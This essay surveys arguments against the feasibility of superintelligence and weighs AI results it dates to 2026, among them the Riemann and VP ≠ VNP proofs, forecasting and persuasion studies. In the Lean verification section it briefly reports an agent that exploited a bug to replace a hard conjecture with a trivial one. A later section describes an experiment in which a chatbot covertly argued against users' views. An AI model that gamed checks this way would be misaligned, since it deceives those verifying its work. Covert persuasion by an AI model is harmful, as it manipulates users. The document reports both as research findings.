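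Kelly's remaining argument concerns cost. In theory, any computer with unlimited time and memory can run any computation, but real computers have neither. He therefore expects that only something very like living brain tissue could think like a human in real time, and that making such tissue would cost more than making a human. This argument applies to brain emulation but leaves other routes open. Kelly expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that do not exist in nature, as they invented aeroplanes with fixed wings and propellers. His list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create a greater one.

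### Bodies, culture and tools

Chollet argues through most of his 2017 essay that intelligence belongs to a whole situation and not to a brain. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. A talented person born 10,000 years ago had a few thousand words, no writing and little to learn. On this view, improving the brain alone is like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Civilisation designs AI systems, and no individual could do it alone, so Chollet concludes that no individual AI system could design a better one alone either.

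The argument depends on the premise that a much better mind, placed in the same culture with the same tools, would achieve little more than we do. Chollet's evidence is that people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve proportionally more. MIRI replies that all human brains have similar designs, so differences among people are weak evidence about what a different design could do. The fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that an animal with a somewhat different brain couldn't reach the Moon. Humans depend on their surroundings just as chimpanzees do, yet humans achieve far more.

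AI systems also have access to human culture. A language model is trained on much of what people have written, and it can use the same software, libraries and laboratories as a human researcher. Its copies may be able to develop their own culture, which Genewein and colleagues think could eventually evolve much faster than ours, because people have to compress what they know into words that others must then interpret.

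For some skills, a machine doesn't need to inherit human culture. People developed the art of Go over centuries, and no one could rediscover it alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, taught itself to play better than any human in three days without studying human games. MIRI sees no reason why a machine couldn't do the same for scientific reasoning. Science is harder to learn this way because the answers have to come from the world, but Chollet's claim is about minds in general, so one clear exception shows that it needs restricting.

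Chollet adds that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. He argues that robots help to build better robots, empires use their armies to gain more territory, and science builds on science, yet bottlenecks keep progress roughly linear. MIRI responds that the world economy has grown exponentially despite countless bottlenecks. This refutes the claim that complex systems never grow exponentially, but growth of 3% a year is too slow to count as an explosion.

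These disagreements are almost entirely about speed. Chollet accepts in the same essay that civilisation may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than a single human. He expects this to take a long time and involve a great many people, and he denies that a single system would then rapidly pull ahead. Someone could agree with the whole essay and still expect superintelligence by 2100.

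### Complex systems without models

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), where they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer objections. It has four steps:

1. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
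2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, which is a person living in a natural and social environment. Such systems keep evolving, depend on context and never settle into a fixed range of states.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer program can reproduce intelligent behaviour.

The third step relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith give an example of a non-ergodic process, in which the average over a crowd doesn't predict what will happen to one person. In their gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so a large crowd of players gains 5% per round on average. But a typical player has about as many losses as wins, and a win followed by a loss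 multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 each on average, because a few are very rich, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic in a far less orderly way. A conversation creates its own context, and what people want from it changes as they talk. Machine learning assumes that the situations a system encounters in use come from the same distribution as its training data. If the world keeps producing new kinds of situations, excellent results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

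An obvious reply is that the brain is a physical system and computers can simulate physical systems. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, agree that the brain is physical. They answer that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything around them, which nobody could ever measure. They accept that a computer could use the necessary equations and measurements if we had them, but deny that we can obtain them. Their argument is therefore about whether AGI is attainable. They call it impossible, but concede that it might not break any law of nature.

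The weakest step is the last one, because it assumes that a machine needs a model of the whole system to behave intelligently. Engineers built aeroplanes without a complete model of a bird. Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. No brain contains a complete mathematical model of the weather or of other people, so it must be possible to cope with an open world without one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that brains manage this because brains do not run algorithms. But that answer would assume that an algorithm couldn't manage it too, which is what they set out to prove.

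Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines would fail tests if the material was new to them and kept being renewed because, in their view, machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data. They rightly warn that many tests don't meet this standard. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known programming benchmark, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions without looking them up. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a flawed test can't show that an ability is missing. Results from ARC-AGI-3 count against their prediction, since GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people did. These results don't refute the prediction, because each game has fixed rules, unlike real life.

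### A proof about learning from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer something more precise, a proof that building a human-like AI from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic amount of computing is enough for large cases. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could in principle do it. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

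They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations paired with what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, but the resulting program has to fit within a fixed amount of memory. The program only has to do slightly better than random guessing, and her method doesn't have to work every time. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses to a situation would be human-like, for example, a random guess is right 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better than that.

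The proof links this task to another one, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already knew to be intractable. It starts with a source of paired data, in which each item x comes with a label y that is either 0 or 1. Someone guarantees that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does better than guessing, apart from a negligible margin. The problem is to find out which. The argument then runs as follows:

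1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method that achieves her goal at least some of the time.
2. Give her method the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if each x were a situation and each y were a human response.
3. Test the program that her method produces on fresh pairs. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, then almost certainly no short program can predict the labels.
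5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. No such solution exists, so Ingenia's fast method doesn't exist either.

The conclusion assumes that some problems of this kind have no fast solution, which is widely believed but unproven. Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this conclusion that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that systems which seem human-like are "decoys".

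Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the second step is flawed. Ingenia needs a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof gives her data that could come from almost any source. Her method might work well on human behaviour and fail on those data, in which case there is no contradiction. The theorem therefore applies only to a method that can learn from every source, which is much more than Ingenia needs.

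The difference matters because some sources are designed to be hard to learn from. A good cipher with a fixed key is a short program, yet nobody can work out its rule from examples in a reasonable time. Human behaviour has far more structure. People greet friends, avoid fires and follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy shows how much the proof leaves out by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that machines can't learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, although machines have done this for over a decade. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

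To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and then show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. One possible argument is that people can carry out ciphers with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is as hard to predict as a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that the data might include the intermediate steps or the program for the cipher, which could make learning easy. If the key is secret, neither a machine nor a human onlooker can predict the output. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour can't be learned, not that it can be.

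Children are another difficulty for the conclusion, because they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. Evolution has given them starting assumptions that make this possible. The theorem does not show that engineers can't find equally good assumptions for machines, though they might never find them.

van Rooij and colleagues also make their view hard to refute with evidence. They say that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough, so a success counts only as a sign of a bad test. Even a sound version of their proof would apply to one route, which is learning to imitate people. It would show that this route is unattainable, but a superintelligence has to get better results than people and does not have to resemble them. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any human and never learned to play like one.

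### Gödel's theorem and human understanding

The best-known argument from logic begins with a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel showed that in any formal system that is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, one can construct a statement that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the statement, it would be proving something false. So the system can't prove it, which means the statement is true.

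The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which argues against Lucas, quotes his reasoning that a machine is a formal system in physical form, so for each machine there is a true statement that it can't prove but we can see to be true. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argues that if some formal system F contained every method of proof available to human mathematicians, we could see that F's own Gödel statement is true although F can't prove it, which is a contradiction. He concludes that human understanding is not computable.

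Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, and F itself can prove that much. To go further than F, we would have to know that F is consistent. But if F contained every method that mathematicians use, it would be enormously complicated, and mathematicians have sometimes relied on principles that turned out to be contradictory. We may therefore be unable to tell whether F is consistent, just as F cannot prove its own consistency.

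According to MIRI, the standard reply is to ask why the argument doesn't rule out humans too. The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so without contradiction, but this doesn't show that Lucas is less intelligent than the rest of us. Every reasoner has blind spots of this kind, and a reasoner can have one and still be much better than people at nearly everything.

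Penrose's conclusion, unlike the previous ones, would bear on whether superintelligence is possible in principle. It would apply only to ordinary computers, though, since engineers could still try to build machines that used the same physics as the brain. His argument implies that every such computer will miss some truths, but a computer could miss those and still prove far more theorems than any mathematician. The fact that mathematics is now among AI systems' strongest subjects therefore doesn't contradict his argument, though it is awkward for him because he located the human advantage there.

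### Limits that bind any mind

Other limits are undisputed and apply to both people and machines. Genewein and colleagues list several and conclude that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They also think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability. These conclusions are compatible, because a mind that can't do everything could still do much more than people can.

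**Undecidable problems**, such as telling whether any given program will eventually stop, have no general solution. A superintelligence would face this limit, but so do people, and it could still be much better than a human programmer at analysing the programs that people actually write.

**Problems that are hard in the worst case** have a solution, but finding it can take too long. Suppose you want to fill a lorry exactly by checking every combination of crates. Each extra crate doubles the number of combinations, so a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more crates. However, a better method may skip most of the combinations, and filling 99% of the lorry is usually good enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often need far less computation than the worst case would require.

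**Chaotic systems** amplify small errors. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely makes the initial error 1,000 times smaller, but ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the new forecast becomes as bad as the old one only about 20 days later. In general, if measurements improve by a factor of k, the forecast gains 2 × log₂ k days.

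| Improvement in measurement or computing speed | Extra days of forecast | Extra crates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 20 | 10 |
| 1 million times | 40 | 20 |
| 1 billion times | 60 | 30 |

No realistic improvement would let a forecaster predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year. But if today's forecasts are useful up to ten days ahead, a forecaster who could make useful forecasts 30 days ahead would be far better than any human, and farmers and airlines would pay a great deal for the extra 20 days.

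Kelly argues that progress depends on **experiments that run in real time**, and he calls the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds it back "thinkism". Nobody could work out how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments have to produce them, and living things grow at their own pace. This is a strong argument against very fast progress in medicine, but a weaker one in fields where simulation works, such as chip design.

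Better thinking can still reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a laboratory needs five experiments in a row, each lasting a year, because its first four hypotheses are wrong. A researcher who only thought faster would still need five years, but one with better judgment might reach the right hypothesis on the second attempt and finish in two. The need for experiments therefore constrains the speed of progress much more than how far a machine could eventually surpass us.

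The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that **missing data** can leave a decision with no uniquely best answer. In a US election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of those who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had answered. Without assumptions about the rest, Trump's true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A poll ten times as large would not narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same. Pollsters give a single figure only by assuming that people who don't answer resemble those who do.

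The same problem is unavoidable in medicine, because a doctor can never observe how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment. Suppose the old drug cures 50% of patients and the evidence on a new one is compatible with any cure rate from 30% to 90%. Decision theorists have proposed several reasonable rules for such cases.

- **Choose the best worst case.** The old drug cures at least 50% and the new one might cure only 30%, so choose the old drug.
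- **Minimise the greatest possible regret.** With the old drug, you might miss out on 40 percentage points (90 − 50). With the new one, you might lose 20 (50 − 30). Choose the new drug.
- **Maximise the expected result.** If every rate from 30% to 90% seems equally likely, the new drug cures 60% on average, so choose it. If you expect low rates, choose the old one.

More intelligence would not reveal which rule is correct, because the rules differ in their attitude to risk, not in how well they use the evidence. Dominitz and Manski conclude that current machine learning is not on a path to handling missing data better than people do. They found that researchers in the field mostly fill the gaps with artificial values, assuming the data are missing at random. This is a fair criticism of common practice, but a system given Manski's work could calculate his ranges. Dominitz and Manski also admit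 it would be foolhardy to insist that no other kind of intelligence could ever find a clear choice where we see none.

Even without such a discovery, a machine could do better than people by finding out more. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters follow up with people who didn't respond and compare past polls with election results, to learn how much respondents and nonrespondents usually differ. A system better at designing such studies would face a narrower range of possibilities and make better decisions under any of the three rules.

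## What superhuman results so far show

Machines already outperform every human at some tasks, which proves that superhuman performance at those tasks is possible. How strongly this supports the feasibility of general superintelligence depends on how many other tasks resemble them.

### Games and proteins

Chess programs played like weak amateurs in the 1960s, and today no human has a realistic chance against a good one. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. A year later, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, which no person can do unaided. Biologists often needed months or years of laboratory work to find a single shape.

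Human ability was clearly not the upper limit in these fields. But people designed each program for one kind of problem, and AlphaGo could not play chess. The results are therefore compatible with Kelly's view that a mind which does everything must be worse than specialists at each task.

### Four problems in three months

Between September and November 2026, language models solved or helped solve four famous problems in mathematics. All four proofs have been written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

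The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Under a particular smooth outside force, the equations make the fluid's speed infinite at some point after a finite time. No real fluid does this, so the equations must fail to describe real fluids there. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of running time.

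How much people contributed is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a related problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI tackled the proof after it became aware of their method, which OpenAI denies. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy use of AI, proved that the breakdown can happen without any outside force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

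Waves can focus very intensely, but the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, implies that they can do so only briefly, so at a typical moment the focusing is far milder than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension, and the key was a new auxiliary equation, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The model produced the proof on 18 October, and the Lean version was ready the next day. People contributed mainly afterwards, when OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups that would try to understand the manuscripts, which the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls "raw research data".

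VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, too, some of the determinant's terms have minus signs and none of the permanent's do. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find a 20-by-20 determinant in several thousand steps even though it has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

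In technical terms, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent of an n-by-n grid grows faster than any fixed power of n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound in the proof by Anthropic's Claude as

2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

where Ω allows for a constant factor in the exponent. Ignoring that constant, this equals n raised to the power (log₂ n)^(1/3). The power is 3 when n is 2²⁷, about 134 million, and 10 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. It rises without limit, as the conjecture requires, but very slowly. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out, so the true difficulty of the permanent could be far greater than the proof shows.

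People did very little of the work on this proof. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ in some key steps.

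### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if this is true, we have the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

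Alpöge released a proof on 20 November, after months of work with Claude. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes choosing the approach, which combined two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and identifying the corresponding situation for the real problem. Alpöge says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", making dozens of suggestions that left Alpöge in awe. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

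The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper that a person could read. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day:

1. They confirmed that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it long before.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
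3. Two independent tools compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The third check guards against the trick in the study Genewein and colleagues describe, where an agent used a bug to replace a hard conjecture with a trivial one. Together, the four checks are stronger than ordinary refereeing, in which a few people read a paper and may miss a mistake.

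But nobody understands the proof yet. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. In October, human experts worked this out for another AI result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is a weaker statement about the same function (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

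### Whether this differs from AlphaGo

AlphaGo's designers built it for one game, whereas the proofs came from versions of language models that can also write software, translate and discuss a contract. A general system has now outperformed every specialist on some of the hardest problems in their own field. This answers sceptics who accept AlphaGo's results but think that a system loses too much performance by being general. The proofs don't show that the same system is superhuman at anything else. The strongest of these models were unreleased when they produced the proofs, so outsiders could not test them on other work.

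The mathematics is much like Go, though, in having a clear test of success. A game of Go has a winner, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, so a system can try huge numbers of ideas and keep what works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". This would include many parts of AI research, chip design and programming, but not tasks where people can't agree on how to score the results.

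Mathematics, unlike Go, has no fixed list of moves to choose from, so the proofs bear on the abstraction barrier, the worry that systems trained on human writing can't go beyond human concepts. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". By November experts were more impressed. 张 reports that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge considered the VP ≠ VNP result far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques.

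A technique can be new without requiring a new concept of the kind that Newton's predecessors lacked. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. No person has mastered all of that, so a system that could combine it would have a large advantage over mathematicians even if people had developed every idea it used. The proofs show that existing human concepts can achieve much more than people have achieved with them. It will be easier to judge whether the proofs also contain new concepts once someone can explain them.

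Some of the advantage may come from effort rather than intelligence. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress on Erdős's conjecture because they believed it was true, so few looked for a counterexample. The same may apply to the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any method for solving certain logic puzzles must be. Hundreds of papers had assumed it was true before OpenAI's system proved it false in October. AI agents can work on an unfashionable idea without risking a career. This explanation fits the Riemann hypothesis less well, because mathematicians had tried to prove it for over 150 years.

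Selection could also make AI look better than it is. If models attempted a thousand famous problems and solved the ten that happened to suit them, we would hear mainly about the ten. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, but that figure means little without the number of failures. Yudkowsky argues that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. His argument seems right for that problem, but it doesn't show how often the models fail on others.

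### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that chess is a poor guide to most human tasks. A person's limited memory and speed matter a great deal in chess. In many other tasks, they thought, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already close to that limit. They gave two testable examples, predicting that AI would not greatly outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

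The directly comparable evidence on forecasting is old and predates every model that produced the mathematical results of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives models and people questions about future events. In October 2025 it reported an average error score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The reported scores are roughly what forecasters would get if they always gave the right answer a probability of 72% and 68%, respectively. This matched the prediction that models would not greatly outperform superforecasters. On the institute's trend line, models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, which would still be consistent with the prediction.

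The Riemann proof accidentally tested both kinds of forecaster. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one in about 2035, Mowshowitz reports. Claude did no better when somebody asked it about the chance of success within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". When asked afterwards about its mistakes, it said the largest was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. One question proves little, but a forecaster far beyond human level would probably have considered that possibility.

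The prediction has been less accurate for persuasion. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Given that margin, trained persuaders are evidently not close to the limit of what is possible.

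Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they had predicted something narrower. Although giving to charity costs money, it is not clearly against the donor's interest, because the donor may be glad to have given. A direct test would compare AI with experienced salespeople at getting customers to accept a bad deal, but researchers could hardly run that test with real money. The study refutes the general reasoning behind the prediction more clearly than the prediction itself.

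*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla in November 2026, reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot argued covertly against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points. The experiment included no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI outperforms people. But it counts against the idea that a very persuasive system could change minds unnoticed, since most of the effect seems to depend on people engaging with an argument.

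### Tasks that nobody can score

Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, revised their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the 2025 essay had counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They still think how fast AI affects society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable the machines are.

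They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, and the results so far support this. Models that proved theorems no mathematician could prove have performed close to chance at choosing the better of two research proposals, and GPT-6 Astra failed more than half of a set of routine office workflows. We would expect this gap if the models improve mainly through trial and error against an automatic check.

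Persuasion is harder to classify. A conversation about a donation is open-ended, since no rule determines what to say next and the listener can raise any objection, but the result is easy to measure in money. The important distinction may therefore be whether someone can score the outcome, however open-ended the task is. Charities can count donations at once, while the value of a research programme may take ten years to emerge, by which time the models will be obsolete.

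Part of the gap may also exist because success is harder to recognise in some fields. If a model wrote a better history of the French Revolution than any historian could, reviewers would disagree about it for years, and no automatic check could settle the matter. So the lack of recognised superhuman results in such fields is weaker evidence of low ability than a failed proof would be. This difficulty can't explain failures that anyone can see, such as an office task left half done.

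In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks that involved controlling a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is some evidence of generality, since language models are not designed mainly to move limbs, but the performance is hardly superhuman. Supporters of a purely mental definition can disregard this result, and Genewein and colleagues exclude progress in robotics from their analysis.

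### The record against the DeepMind threshold

The table applies the fixed-year test for superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues propose to the results of 2026.

| Part of the threshold | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Needs much less time than the experts | 88 hours for Navier–Stokes | met in mathematics |
| Beats tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years | solved problems that had been open for 35 to 167 years | untested, but plausible in mathematics |
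| Does so reliably | no published count of failed attempts; P versus NP still open | untested |
| Beats the best individual where a group would do worse | debating champions in persuasion; no such result for poets or novelists | met in places, mostly untested |
| Covers virtually all tasks and domains | fails many office tasks and cannot reliably control a simulated body | unmet |

The mathematical results don't settle how AI compares with a large group of experts. Mathematicians have surely put far less work into the Riemann hypothesis than the test's 300,000 expert-years, and we don't know what 30,000 number theorists would have achieved if someone had organised and paid them to work on it for ten years.

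Hours of labour do not seem to be the main difference between the agents in the Navier–Stokes run and human mathematicians. The run took 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year, which 30,000 experts would match in less than four eight-hour days. An agent may achieve much more in an hour than a mathematician does, or the agents may have combined their work unusually well. They may also simply have tried thousands of approaches in parallel, which would be little evidence that they can run something like a corporation, where the parts of the work depend on one another.

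The other test that Genewein and colleagues discuss is human obsolescence, or whether people still add anything. Results from a single week in November differ on this test. Claude proved VP ≠ VNP with help only on the presentation, whereas the Riemann proof depended on Alpöge's choice of approach. Anthropic could test how much that choice mattered by giving the same model the hypothesis, the mathematics known on 6 October and the same computing budget, and letting it work without Alpöge.
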